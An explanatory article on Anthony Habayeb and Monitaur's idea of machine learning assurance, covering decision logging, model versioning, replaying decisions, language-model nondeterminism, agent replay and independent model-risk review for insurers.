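# Anthony Habayeb on machine learning assurance and lifecycle model governance

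## Who Anthony Habayeb is and what he means by machine learning assurance

Anthony Habayeb is co-founder and chief executive of Monitaur, a Boston company that sells software for governing artificial intelligence, mainly to insurers. He argues that a computer model that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a life-insurance policy needs to be backed, as a company's accounts are, by records complete enough for someone who did not build the model to check its work. Monitaur calls producing and checking those records "machine learning assurance". The word "assurance" and much of the reasoning behind the idea come from accounting.

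Habayeb came from business. Carrier Management (2023), a trade publication for insurance executives, reported that he had worked as a strategic consultant at Accenture, held executive posts at Yahoo, the newspaper group Gannett and the job site Monster, and advised the AI companies Authess, Talla and Frase. Around 2016 he became, in his words, "pretty obsessed" with what AI might do. In 2019 he started Monitaur with Andrew Clark as chief technology officer and Michael Herman as lead engineer. He also works close to the regulators. NOLHGA's biography, *Anthony Habayeb*, lists a directorship at the IRES Foundation, an educational body tied to insurance examiners, and frequent contributions to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators agree on common texts.

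Clark brought the accounting background to Monitaur. He took a first degree in accounting and was working toward a licence as a certified public accountant until he "realized accounting was rather boring", as he put it in RE•WORK's *How is AI transforming finance*. He went on to a master's degree in data science, built machine-learning tools for financial auditing at a manufacturer, and then joined the bank Capital One, where he was Principal Machine Learning Auditor. The Org's *Andrew Clark* also lists earlier posts in IT audit, the branch of auditing that examines computer systems. *Dr. Andrew Clark*, his biography on the site of The AI Fundamentalists, a podcast he co-hosts, mentions work for ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, and on AI standards at the standards bodies ISO and NIST. He was using Monitaur's vocabulary before the company existed. While still at Capital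 One, he described internal audit to RE•WORK as the third line of defense. In that scheme the business owns a risk, a separate risk function checks it, and internal audit gives assurance that the controls work.

### Models, controls and audits

A model is a procedure that takes facts about a case, such as an applicant's age, income and medical history, and returns a prediction or a decision. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule from past cases instead of a person writing it by hand. The result may combine so many inputs that even its developers cannot say what the rule is. Model risk is the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or from a sound model used wrongly. For example, a model fitted to one state's drivers may be accurate there but set the wrong prices for drivers in another state.

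A control is a defined step that prevents or detects an error, such as a second signature on a large payment, a test that a model must pass before release, or a limit on who can change its code. In a financial audit, an independent accountant examines a company's accounts against agreed accounting standards and states an opinion on them. The accountant tests the controls, traces a sample of entries back to invoices and bank statements, and recalculates some of the figures rather than relying on the company's totals. Banks have a related practice called model-risk management. They list their models, test them, have people other than the developers challenge them, and monitor them in use, with more effort where more is at stake. US bank regulators set out the practice in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7.

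Machine learning assurance borrows from both. Monitaur's *Machine Learning Assurance Whitepaper*, the download page for the company's main early document, defines it as a controls-based process that "establishes confidence and verifiability through software and human oversight". The document itself defines it more loosely as "the process of building trust in machine learning and its decisions". The first definition is more useful because it names the means as well as the aim. It also includes both confidence and verifiability, which can exist without each other. Good marketing can produce confidence, but verifiability requires records that somebody can test.

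### From five tenets to three principles

An early post, Monitaur's *A brief introduction to Machine Learning Assurance*, divides the process into five tenets. "Holistic business process understanding" means having answers to eight questions about a model, including what the business wants from it, what could go wrong, where the data comes from, and how the team tested and deployed it. Logging means keeping reliable records of inputs and decisions. Verifiability means being able to go back to one decision and examine it under the conditions at the time; the company's example is a $10,000 increase in somebody's credit limit, examined months later. Reperformance means running that decision again. The fifth tenet, objective third parties, calls for scrutiny by people with no stake in the work.

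Monitaur's white paper, *Machine Learning Assurance*, which cites sources consulted in early 2020, has three principles instead. It repeats the eight questions word for word under a new heading, "operational system context". It moves logging and reperformance, along with their examples, from their own headings into verifiability. This merger is sensible enough, since rerunning a decision proves little without a record of the original to compare it with. Objective third parties keep their place. One table still has the heading "Five Stages of MLA" above three rows.

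Besides tidying the post, the white paper makes two substantive changes. First, each stage in the post prepares for the next, whereas the white paper's principles must be met together, because an objective reviewer can do no useful work without context and something to verify. Second, the white paper specifies that the third party may be "internal or external auditors", so an insurer's own audit department qualifies. That is a weaker requirement than "third party" suggests, and weaker than the audit of a listed company's accounts, which an outside firm has to sign.

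Monitaur then ties the principles to CRISP-DM, which a European Union project drew up in the 1990s to describe data projects in six stages: understanding the business problem, understanding the data, preparing the data, modeling, evaluation and deployment. Clark had adapted it for auditors in ISACA's journal in 2018. The company claimed its software supported the last two stages, so most of the evidence about the earlier ones had to come from what people wrote down.

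### The argument in premises

Habayeb has never set out his case as a formal argument. Put together from his articles and interviews and from the company's texts, it runs like this:

1. Models make decisions with serious consequences for people.
2. People outside the team that built a model cannot see how it reached its decisions.
3. In comparable processes, company accounts above all, trust rests on evidence that an independent person can check.
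4. Models that make consequential decisions therefore need such evidence.
5. Having the evidence speeds the adoption of models.

Both premises are Habayeb's own. On the first, he listed decisions about "your health, your finances, your employment, your insurance" in an undated interview with Inside Analysis. On the second, he makes two different complaints. In an early company newsletter, *Following the Thread*, he highlighted a survey in which 65% of executives could not explain how their AI models work. He also complained to Inside Analysis that compliance managers and auditors have nowhere to look up what a model decided and which inputs went into the decision. Good records solve the second of these problems but not the first, since a complete log of inputs and outputs can still leave the rule connecting them unclear. Monitaur has always emphasized the log, and in a 2026 post the company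 listed "explainability is a feature" among its founding opinions.

The third premise is a reconstruction. Habayeb comes closest to stating it when he imagines himself as an auditor who does not care what the data science team says happened: "I want to test that myself." The general claim, on which the argument mostly depends, comes from the white paper's comparisons to financial auditing. The analogy is also weakest here. An accountant can fail a set of accounts by measuring them against agreed standards. The white paper has a method for collecting and checking evidence, but no comparable standard by which an auditor could pass or fail a model.

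Habayeb does state the conclusion in step 4. Habayeb (2021) opens *Viewpoint*, an article for insurers, with the dispute over credit limits on Apple's card. He tells companies that they must be ready to show how they designed their models, how they chose their data and what they did about bias. His company goes further and would allow high-risk models to be used only with objective third-party assurance.

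Premise 5 is aimed at the insurer, which has to pay for assurance. A regulator could accept the first four premises and require assurance even if it slowed every launch.

### Does governance speed adoption?

According to Monitaur's early texts, useful models stay in test environments because compliance staff or regulators will not clear what they cannot inspect, and assurance gets them out. Habayeb's 2021 article is more careful than its sales pitch suggests. In it, he credits AI with getting an insurer's products to market faster, and governance with letting the insurer deploy with confidence. By early 2026, in Monitaur's *CIO chat*, he was also saying that better structure helps managers inside the company rank AI projects, see what is going on and measure the results, a benefit he called "really obvious and intuitive".

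In the same interview, he gives the only number he attaches to the claim, saying that companies further along in AI governance see two to three times better returns on their AI investment. The figure reappeared that February in Monitaur's *AI Governance Newsletter* (2026). Neither text gives a source, a sample or a definition of "more advanced". Even a well-sourced figure would not show that governance caused the returns, since a firm with capable managers and money to spend will probably have both better governance and better returns.

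The white paper includes two invented stories. In the first, ACME Hospital hires a consultancy called Data Wranglers to build a model that will reduce readmissions. The compliance department cannot verify decisions about individual patients, and Monitaur's logging restores confidence. In the second, Pinnacle Insurance has an accurate life-insurance model that is stuck in testing because nobody can rerun its decisions for the state regulator. The regulator approves the model once Monitaur's records are available. The headings call each story a "case study", but the text introduces each as an "illustrative example". They show how Monitaur expects its logging to work, but are not evidence that it does.

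Real customers came later, and Monitaur has published accounts of several:

- An unnamed Fortune 200 firm, in Monitaur's *How a Fortune 200 financial services company scaled AI projects*, wrote its AI governance policy in 32 days. Its manager estimated that a law firm or systems integrator would have taken most of a year and cost at least three times as much.
- An unnamed insurer, in Monitaur's *Building trust and transparency in 90 days with AI governance in insurance*, saved 30% against the price of outside contractors.
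- A large property and casualty insurer, in Monitaur's *How a leading insurer leveraged AI governance automation to accelerate growth*, automated work that its data scientists had been doing by hand. Previously they had to produce the evidence for every control again whenever a model changed, however slightly.
- CAPE Analytics, a property-data company and the only one of the four with a name, went from policy to proof in under 100 days. Its general counsel says in Monitaur's *Revolutionising InsurTech with simplified model governance* that the ready-made library of controls "saved us months".

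These savings may all be real, but every comparison is with a slower or more expensive kind of governance, not with having none. In the third account, manual governance had itself been delaying models. Testing premise 5 would require the time from proposal to use, measured before and after the program was adopted, or at similar firms with and without it. None of the four accounts gives that time. The CAPE account includes a promise of faster sales cycles but no figure.

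Two of the accounts do report growth. The Fortune 200 firm's headline is eightfold growth in AI projects within six months, but the manager Monitaur quotes describes an eightfold increase in "AI model inventory". An inventory grows when someone counts existing models, which is what a new governance program does first. The insurer that saved 30% tripled its project inventory in six months, and Monitaur does mention new initiatives in that case. It also mentions rising internal demand for AI from vendors, which would have brought in projects anyway.

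By contrast, a contributor to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for humanity* recalls that governance "often slowed things down" and that many of the people in charge of it seemed remote from the technology. Habayeb raised a similar concern about a questionnaire that state regulators were trying out in 2026. In Monitaur's *NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot*, he warned that the questionnaire's demands for detail on data could mean "a lot of effort" without clear value.

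Others share his optimistic view. In a webinar recorded in *AI Governance* (Srinivasan, 2026), Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School said that the fastest cars need the best brakes. But he added that AI is being adopted faster than anyone can work out which brakes it needs. If so, missing governance is not what holds most adoption back. Monitaur allowed for this in 2020, when it warned that without controls deployments would "stall or deploy irresponsibly". Governance can speed up deployments that would otherwise stall, but it delays those that would otherwise go ahead irresponsibly, and the reason to accept that delay is safety.

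So a narrower version of premise 5 is plausible, that evidence speeds adoption when someone who can block adoption asks for evidence. CAPE fits this version because its clients are regulated financial institutions that wanted proof. An insurer facing a state examiner also fits, which partly explains why Monitaur ended up in insurance.

### From health care to insurance, and from "assurance" to "governance"

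Monitaur began with a wider market than insurance in mind. The white paper's first example is radiology, and it treats hospitals, lenders and insurers as equally good prospects. In a June 2023 article, Habayeb wrote that the hope of changing the fight against cancer had inspired him personally, and that along the way "we found the insurance industry". By its $2.6 million seed round, reported in Coverager's *MTech backs Monitaur*, the company was presenting its product as software for insurers' predictive models. Habayeb told Carrier Management in March 2023 that insurance regulation was "decentralized and complex", which left an opening for software between the technology and the rules. The company had just raised another $4.6 million and recruited Evan Daniels, who had until recently headed Arizona's insurance regulator, as an adviser. Monitaur's unsigned, first-person 2026 post *Visionary.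 Customer Favorite. Leader* describes the focus on insurance as deliberate, because insurers took risk seriously and would buy early. Habayeb's 2023 account, in which the founders came upon insurance as they went, fits the early documents better.

The vocabulary changed more slowly. Habayeb's 2021 article presents "artificial intelligence governance" and "machine learning assurance" together as two young fields, and his 2023 article still pairs the words. Monitaur's newsletter was still called the *ML Assurance Newsletter* in June 2023, but by December 2025 it was the *AI Governance Newsletter*. Monitaur's *Governance as a roadmap for AI transformation in insurance*, from autumn 2025, described governance as an "enabler" and compliance as "table stakes", the minimum for taking part.

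Habayeb has fairly consistently described governance as the means of achieving assurance. "You achieve assurance through good governance," he told Inside Analysis, and the phrase "AI assurances, through governance" still appears in the 2026 post. The older idea also appears in the 2025 interview, in the "package of proof" that regulators were preparing to ask for in financial exams.

Governance, the newer word, does cover more, though. It includes policies, inventories and the AI that insurers buy from vendors, while the five tenets dealt mostly with single decisions and whether anyone could check them. According to Monitaur, the large property and casualty insurer had more than 180 projects under governance and 44 models connected to the software that logs decisions and keeps old versions. Projects and models are different units, so the two figures don't form a ratio, but they do suggest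 that an insurer can govern many systems in the new sense without having the records that assurance in the old sense requires.

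## Records, model versions and replaying a decision

The records that assurance requires are of several sorts, and people easily run them together. Each answers its own question:

- Documentation covers what a model is for, where its data came from, and how the team built and tested it. What did the company set out to do?
- A transaction record holds the inputs, output, model version and time of a single decision. What happened in this case?
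- Versioning gives every changed form of a model its own label and keeps the old forms. Which model made the decision?
- Reperformance is a rerun of the decision with the same inputs and the same version. Does the model really produce the output in the record?

A company can have documentation, transaction records or old model versions without having the others. An insurer that documents its model thoroughly but keeps no transaction records can't say what the model decided for a particular customer. An insurer that logs every decision but discards old models can look up a decision from last March but can't test it.

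### What Monitaur's software recorded

According to the white paper, Monitaur recorded every input the model considered (such as a credit score or a patient's blood pressure), the prediction, the model version, and descriptive data such as the names of the developer and the business owner. Sample code for Monitaur's client library, the software a customer installs next to its model, uses a diabetes classifier with Habayeb entered as owner and Clark as developer. Besides the items in the white paper, each record includes the versions of the programming language and the machine-learning library, and hashes of two files, the trained model and the code that feeds inputs into it.

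A hash is a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character in practice gives a different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or a model of several gigabytes. A reviewer who has the string from March can compute the hash of today's file and compare the two. If they differ, the file has changed, even if the version label is the same.

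The reviewer still won't know what changed or whether it matters. Saving the same model again with a newer library can change the file without changing any prediction. Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so replaying a decision requires a stored copy of the model file. Monitaur's library did upload one. According to comments in the sample code, a customer could register a model with both hashes blank, which would leave no original hashes to compare later ones with.

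### The $10,000 credit limit

The white paper gives no figure for its credit-limit example beyond the $10,000 increase, so the rest of the numbers here are constructed. In March, version 1.1 of a model grants the increase to a customer whose recorded income is $84,000 a year. A data-preparation step divides that by twelve, and the model receives $7,000 a month. In October a reviewer replays the decision:

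| What the reviewer runs | Model file | Income the model receives | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1, original preparation | Same as in March | $7,000 a month | $10,000 |
| Version 1.2, original preparation | Different | $7,000 a month | $6,000 |
| Version 1.1, changed preparation | Same as in March | $5,400 a month | $7,500 |
| Version 1.1, original preparation, but the customer really earns $8,400 a year | Same as in March | $7,000 a month | $10,000 |

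Replaying the decision with the right model version gives the original result. A reviewer who used the version live in October would get $6,000 and might conclude that the customer had received $4,000 too much, even though both versions could be working as their developers intended.

The change to the preparation step is harder to diagnose. Over the summer an engineer switched the step from gross to after-tax income, so the model receives a different number and returns a different answer, but the model's own hash still matches. Monitaur's second hash would expose the change only if the hashed file contained the preparation code. A later release of Monitaur's library has an optional list for further processing files, including a preprocessor, but the sample code has it switched off. The insurer could also store the prepared figure of $7,000 and feed that to the model. The replay would then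 match, but it would no longer test the preparation. Keeping both the raw and the prepared inputs is safer.

In the last row, somebody typed an extra zero, so the record shows an income of $84,000 a year for a customer who earns $8,400. The replay matches perfectly, just like the successful one in the first row, even though the decision is wrong.

### What a matching replay proves

A match shows that the stored version turns the stored inputs into the stored output. This makes it unlikely that someone edited the output afterwards, that an employee overrode the model without leaving a note, or that the log has the wrong version. A match is no evidence that the inputs were true, that the model's rule was sensible, or that the log contains every decision the model made.

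Auditors use the same word for a more demanding check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, defines reperformance as the independent execution of procedures or controls that company staff originally performed, and separately defines recalculation as checking mathematical accuracy. An auditor who recalculates the interest on a loan works independently from the terms of the contract, so she can catch a faulty formula. A reviewer who reruns a credit model is using the model under examination to repeat the calculation, which also repeats any error in its formula.

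The standard also covers errors like the extra zero. Auditors who rely on information from the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. For the credit limit, they would compare a sample of recorded incomes with payslips or tax returns. Monitaur's software also allowed automatic checks for implausible values, but these would probably miss the error because $84,000 is an ordinary income.

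Monitaur answers this kind of objection with the white paper's rule that its principles must be met together. It is right that replay was never meant to stand alone. An objective reviewer who asked where the data comes from, one of the eight questions about context, might well go on to look at payslips. But that question is about the model's data in general, and the white paper doesn't require anyone to trace one applicant's income back to a document, which would have caught the error.

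### Replaying a decision and asking "what if"

A company that can rerun a decision can also rerun it with a changed input. Suppose the reviewer corrects the income to $8,400 and version 1.1 now offers no increase. The reviewer learns that the typing error decided the outcome, which a replay with the original inputs could not show.

The white paper uses "counterfactual" for both operations. In a footnote, Monitaur defines it as running a transaction's inputs against the exact model version that first handled them. Two pages later, it adds that the inputs may have "slight variations" for what-if analysis. Only the second use fits the word's ordinary meaning, something contrary to fact. The difference matters to a reviewer because a replay can be checked against the output in the record, while a what-if run has no recorded output to match. A what-if run also depends on a successful replay, because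 if the unchanged inputs do not return $10,000, the reviewer cannot tell how much of a new result comes from the corrected income and how much from a broken replay. Even a sound what-if run is evidence only about the model and cannot show whether a customer on $8,400 would have repaid the debt.

### How much detail is enough

In a September 2023 letter, Habayeb and Clark asked NAIC to add to its draft bulletin on insurers' use of AI that records must be detailed enough for "a competent, independent third party" to understand the inputs and how the output came about. NAIC (2023) published the letter with other comments on the draft. In the draft, NAIC already expected insurers to have policies on keeping data and records, according to JD Supra's *NAIC releases highly-anticipated draft model bulletin on artificial intelligence systems*.

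American auditors work under a very similar test. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard on audit documentation, requires documentation from which "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" can understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. That auditor must also be able to see who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. In the standard's background appendix, the board traces the idea to government auditing, where officials had long reviewed audits they had taken no part in. An outside reviewer of a model likewise examines work that other people did.

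The audit standard is stricter than the letter. It defines an experienced auditor as someone who reasonably understands auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. The board added that definition after commenters asked who would qualify, some of whom argued that only a senior partner could follow everything. The letter does not define "competent", and a data scientist and a state insurance examiner would need quite different records. Under the version of AS 1215 that takes effect on December 15, 2026, auditors must keep their papers for seven years. They may add to a finished file, with a name, date and reason, but may not delete from it. They must also include significant findings that contradict their conclusions. The letter's sentence on records includes none of these requirements.

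The two tests also apply to different people. AS 1215 governs the auditor's working papers, while the letter covers the insurer's own records, which are more like a company's books and invoices. An insurer could therefore pass the letter's test before a reviewer had done any work.

An auditor's papers describe what people did, and another auditor can follow them. The letter's requirement goes further because it includes "how the output was created", which perhaps nobody fully understands. The white paper's partial answer is to attach an explanation to each decision, using Anchors and Grad-CAM. Anchors looks for a short rule under which the model would nearly always give the same prediction, and Grad-CAM marks the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. Both simplify what the model does, so it is uncertain whether a competent third party would accept their explanations as understanding.

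Monitaur also quotes a saying among auditors, "if it isn't documented, it didn't exist". In 2003 the PCAOB considered a similar presumption, that auditors had not done work they had not documented, but dropped the wording after objections. Auditors with gaps in their documentation may still produce other persuasive evidence, though a spoken explanation alone is not enough.

In its own letter to the NAIC, the InsurTech Coalition, a group of technology-based insurance companies, objected to the emphasis on paperwork. It wanted regulators to look at how models affect consumers instead of whether companies had documented every step of development. That is a fair argument for less documentation, but a much weaker one against transaction records, because without them nobody can examine how a model affected a particular consumer.

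### Language models

Monitaur's early records suit a model like the diabetes classifier, where the same file and the same numbers normally give the same answer. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually chooses each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the random choice, so the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Even then, a replay often gives a different answer.

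This happens because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to swap them, and the model then continues from a different text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

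They ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy varied across the twelve combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation on those problems disappeared when they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit. An insurer would have to record the hardware, batch size and numerical precision along with the model version, and the white paper's list includes none of these three.

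How often a replay fails depends on the case. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in five batch settings. The text was identical in four of them and changed in the other, a batch of eight, starting at the 58th token. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the variation affects the wording and also the final answers that software extracts from the text, the part that would matter to a customer. Engineers can remove the variation with special low-level routines that give identical output however a server batches its requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes these routines but argues against making determinism the goal.

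Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave the same output every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters had 12.5% consistency. They concluded that small models are the right choice for regulated work. Five models are too few to show that size was the cause, since the models also differed in design and in the systems that ran them. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. The result still shows that a company can choose a model partly for how reliably its outputs can be reproduced.

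A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no copy of the model file, so it cannot hash or store it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the provider can update the model or change the systems behind it, and that fixing the random seed usually cannot undo such changes. Once the provider withdraws a version, the transaction record is the only evidence left of the decisions made with it, and nobody can check that record by rerunning the model.

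### Agents and their tools

An agent is a language model that a program allows to use tools, such as a database search, and act on the results. If an agent had handled the credit limit in March, it might have found a credit score of 720. By October the same search might return 650. Rerunning the agent against the live database would then test the customer's new circumstances as much as the old decision. To repeat the old decision, the company needs the tool's original output. Khatchadourian (2026) notes in *Replayable Financial Agents* that even a stored output may not be enough, because the agent may make a request on the second run that it did not make on the first.

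Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial cases. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times for 84% of the problems but used its tools in the same order for only 26%. For one problem, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", and a reviewer who compared only the decisions would have missed that just one run had also called the tool for escalating the problem to a human.

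Even the matching decisions need careful reading, because when the software could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, "quarantine" for these tasks, and did not record when it did so. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models, but the requests never included that setting, so some of the variation was probably ordinary randomness. In cases where the decisions changed, the software rewrote the logs and left the tools' results blank. A researcher made these records specifically to study replay, so an insurer's logs deserve at least as much suspicion, and somebody has to audit them before relying on them.

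If an agent gives one answer nine times in ten and another answer the rest of the time, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, or 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. One matching replay of such an agent is therefore weak evidence, and one mismatch doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the record. A reviewer can run the case many times and report how often each decision comes up. That measures how the agent behaves in general, but to review an individual customer's decision, the reviewer needs a detailed log. Hydari and Iqbal would include everything the model received, each tool call and its result, any retries, and the points where a safeguard intervened.

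### Full records and personal data

Such a log holds a lot of information about the customer. Even Monitaur's simple diabetes sample stores a person's number of pregnancies, glucose, insulin, body-mass index and age with every prediction. Keeping these for replay creates a second copy of sensitive data, which thieves can steal and employees can misuse. The white paper lists privacy among the things that "complicate reperformance" and offers no method for dealing with it. It presents the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, mainly as a reason to document more, but the law also prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

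Each of the obvious remedies has a drawback. Deleting the inputs after a year protects the customer but makes a replay impossible. Storing only a hash of the inputs lets a reviewer confirm that a file produced later is the original, but the model cannot run on a hash. Replacing the customer's name with a code works better, because a credit model doesn't need the name and the replay still runs. But a reviewer who wants to check the $84,000 against a payslip has to know whose payslip to ask for, so somebody must keep the key that links codes to people, and the insurer has to limit who can use it.

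Monitaur offered to run its software on the customer's own premises, which avoids sending the data to another company. The InsurTech Coalition worried that a regulator might ask for confidential data and then lose it through carelessness or an attack, so it asked the NAIC to prefer methods of disclosure that involve no transfer of data. An examiner could, for instance, replay decisions on the insurer's own system and take away only the results. Because the insurer would control that system, the examiner would also need to verify the model files and the software before trusting a match between the replayed and recorded decisions.

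## Independent review and its roots in model-risk management

Replaying decisions is only part of a reviewer's work, because many faults start earlier, when a team picks its data or decides to use a model at all. Monitaur therefore asks for evidence from all six stages of CRISP-DM. Andrew Clark (2018) proposed this approach in *The Machine Learning Audit* because machine learning had no standard audit procedure. Monitaur's white paper repeats much of his article, some of it word for word.

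### Evidence at each stage

For a model that sets credit limits, the two texts suggest roughly this evidence:

| Stage | What a reviewer would want to see |
|---|---|
| Business understanding | A statement of what the lender wants from the model and what could go wrong |
| Data understanding | The source and unit of each variable, the lender's right to use it, and which variables move together |
| Data preparation | Code that turns raw data into the model's inputs the same way every time |
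| Modeling | The algorithm, the simpler ones the team tried, and the training date of each version |
| Evaluation | Accuracy on cases the model has not seen, and its answers for invented applicants |
| Deployment | Transaction records, alerts when incoming data changes, and a list of manual fixes |

A model can learn the quirks of its training data and then do badly on new customers, so Clark told auditors to check that the team had held back some data for testing, traditionally 20%. The white paper adds that the team should set this data aside before preparing the rest. If the team fills in missing incomes with an average that includes the test customers, the test is no longer quite fair.

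Clark thought evaluation was arguably the most important stage for an auditor. He suggested feeding a loan model invented applicants, covering every combination of three kinds of neighborhood, three income levels and three ethnic groups, and looking for results the company did not intend. (That makes 27 applicants, although the article gives 84.) An auditor can do this without understanding how the model works. Clark conceded that a thorough check of the three middle stages usually takes statistics and programming, but he thought auditors without those skills could still test samples with help from the team under audit. That help makes audits practical for more companies, but it also makes the audits somewhat less independent.

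He was least interested in deployment. He considered where and how a company ran its algorithm "less of a concern to the auditor", apart from shortcuts such as adding hand-written rules to a model to correct its mistakes. Two years later Monitaur was selling software mainly for logging decisions, which is part of deployment. CRISP-DM also ends with deployment, but the list of stages should include retirement, because a reviewer of old decisions needs to know what happened to withdrawn versions.

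By 2022 Clark was asking for much more than a check of the model. In a letter about a draft risk-management framework for AI from NIST, the US standards institute, Clark (2022) argued that the draft concentrated too much on technical qualities such as explainability. He wanted it to add ordinary IT controls, including limits on access and segregation of duties, so that no one person can both make and approve a change. He also wanted NIST to spell out who does what at each stage, and companies to document why a problem needs AI. Without access limits and segregation of duties, the engineer who trains a model might also be able to release it and edit its log, and a match between the log and a replay would then prove much less. Clark also asked for reperformance, "ideally by objective reviewers", which is a weaker condition than the white paper's.

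### What bank regulators expected from 2011

Unlike CRISP-DM, which has no independent reviewer, SR 11-7 made independent review central. Its substance is in an attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The regulators said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. It is weakened when a reviewer's bonus depends on the model's launch, when the reviewer can't follow the mathematics, or when the head of lending can ignore the reviewer's report.

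Banks were to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired, with its purpose, any limits on its use and the people responsible. They were to validate each model before use and review it at least once a year. In validation, reviewers were to examine whether the design made sense, monitor whether the model still worked as intended, and compare its predictions with what happened. For the credit-limit model, that comparison would mean finding out whether customers with higher limits repaid. The regulators also told banks to track the cases in which staff overruled a model, since frequent overrides suggest that the model needs rebuilding. Documentation had to be detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions.

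Habayeb and Clark's proposal for insurers includes most of this, including documentation that an outsider can follow. Monitaur's white paper covers the comparison with real outcomes least thoroughly. Once a model is live, the paper relies on periodic validation tests and checks for changes in the data, but it doesn't include checking whether the predictions came true.

### A second line instead of a committee

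In Monitaur's August 2023 newsletter, Habayeb commented mostly favorably on the NAIC's draft bulletin. He described many of its requirements as good modeling practice that insurers should want anyway, and he defended its coverage of older statistical models that few people would call AI. But he objected to its suggestion that a central or federated committee should govern AI, arguing that "decisions by committee" would not scale.

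In their September 5 letter to the NAIC, Habayeb and Clark proposed instead that an independent second-line function, outside the organization that develops models, own model-risk management. Experienced and well-paid people with backgrounds in fields such as actuarial work and data science would validate the insurer's AI systems and check whether the documentation met company policy. Habayeb and Clark wanted these reviewers to be "fully independent and incentivized to find issues". Cross-functional groups could still help write policy.

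Habayeb and Clark's case against committees is plausible for an insurer with 180 AI projects, since members with other full-time jobs can't examine them all, but they offered no evidence beyond saying that committees were not proving "hugely successful or scalable". SR 11-7, which they cited elsewhere in the letter, does not support their case. It let banks assign risk control to individuals, committees or both, and described independence as "not an end in itself". The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade body with more than 1,500 members, also disliked the committee. But it wanted insurers to be free to organize themselves, and suggested that one person with authority might do better.

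Paying reviewers by the number of faults they find gives them a reason to report trivial ones. SR 11-7 tied pay to the quality of the validation and the degree of "critical, unbiased review", which would also reward a reviewer for correctly clearing a sound model.

A department of specialists is expensive, and Habayeb and Clark's answer was that effort should be "commensurate" with risk. They thought the draft should use that word more. A model that automates underwriting, the decision whether and on what terms to insure someone, needs far more validation than a bought-in tool that corrects grammar. A model that only advises a human underwriter also needs scrutiny, because it can still do a lot of harm. On this approach, a small insurer with two modest models might need only a part-time reviewer or a consultant. Habayeb and Clark don't specify in the letter how small a review function can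 be and still count as independent.

### Models that insurers buy

Habayeb and Clark wanted the same risk assessment and rules for models an insurer buys as for those it builds. They suggested cutting most of the draft's separate section on vendors. Habayeb has often repeated the point. In Monitaur's September 2025 announcement of a product for governing vendors' AI, he said the goal of governing a system according to its risk should be the same whether the system came from inside or outside the company.

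Habayeb also thinks the problem is growing. Monitaur, summarizing his 2025 conference interview, wrote that insurers' biggest AI risk is in the systems they buy, not the ones they build. He put it more mildly in Monitaur's December newsletter, where he said the biggest risk is "not only what you're building". He added that, according to "some data", 85 to 90% of vendors would have AI in their products by 2027. He didn't name the data, and the figure covers grammar tools as well as underwriting models. Monitaur made a better argument in its November newsletter when it pointed out that insurers usually rely on vendors' answers to questionnaires without independently checking them.

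NAMIC's letter, in the same NAIC file, explains why insurers might hesitate to audit their vendors. The draft called for contracts that gave insurers the right to audit vendors, and for insurers to carry out those audits. NAMIC argued that every vendor would eventually use AI, so insurers would end up auditing all of them, including those that posed little risk, which would be "extremely costly and resource intensive". It added that vendors might refuse, partly to protect trade secrets. NAMIC asked that insurers audit only where the risk justified it, and that they be allowed to rely on an independent audit of the vendor instead of each doing its own.

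Matching the review to a model's risk addresses the complaint about cost, since the grammar tool doesn't need an audit, and the two sides hardly disagree on this. It doesn't help when a vendor won't let an insurer inspect a high-risk underwriting model. Under SR 11-7, a bank with such a vendor could rely more on outside tests. It could change the inputs to see how the output moved, compare the results with another model's, and check predictions against its own customers' behavior. An insurer can do the same if the vendor allows enough test runs. If the vendor doesn't, an insurer that applies the same rules to bought and built models can't buy the model, because no insurer would launch a high-risk model of its own without testing it.

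Large insurers can more credibly threaten to leave a vendor than small ones can. The National Alliance of Life Companies, which represents small and mid-sized insurers, told the NAIC that its members lack the bargaining power for such negotiations. Habayeb and Clark offered a partial answer when they wrote that, in banking, SR 11-7 had pushed vendors to prove good governance before they could win business. They gave no figures, but the mechanism makes sense, because a vendor gains little by refusing one customer when every customer has to ask for the same evidence.

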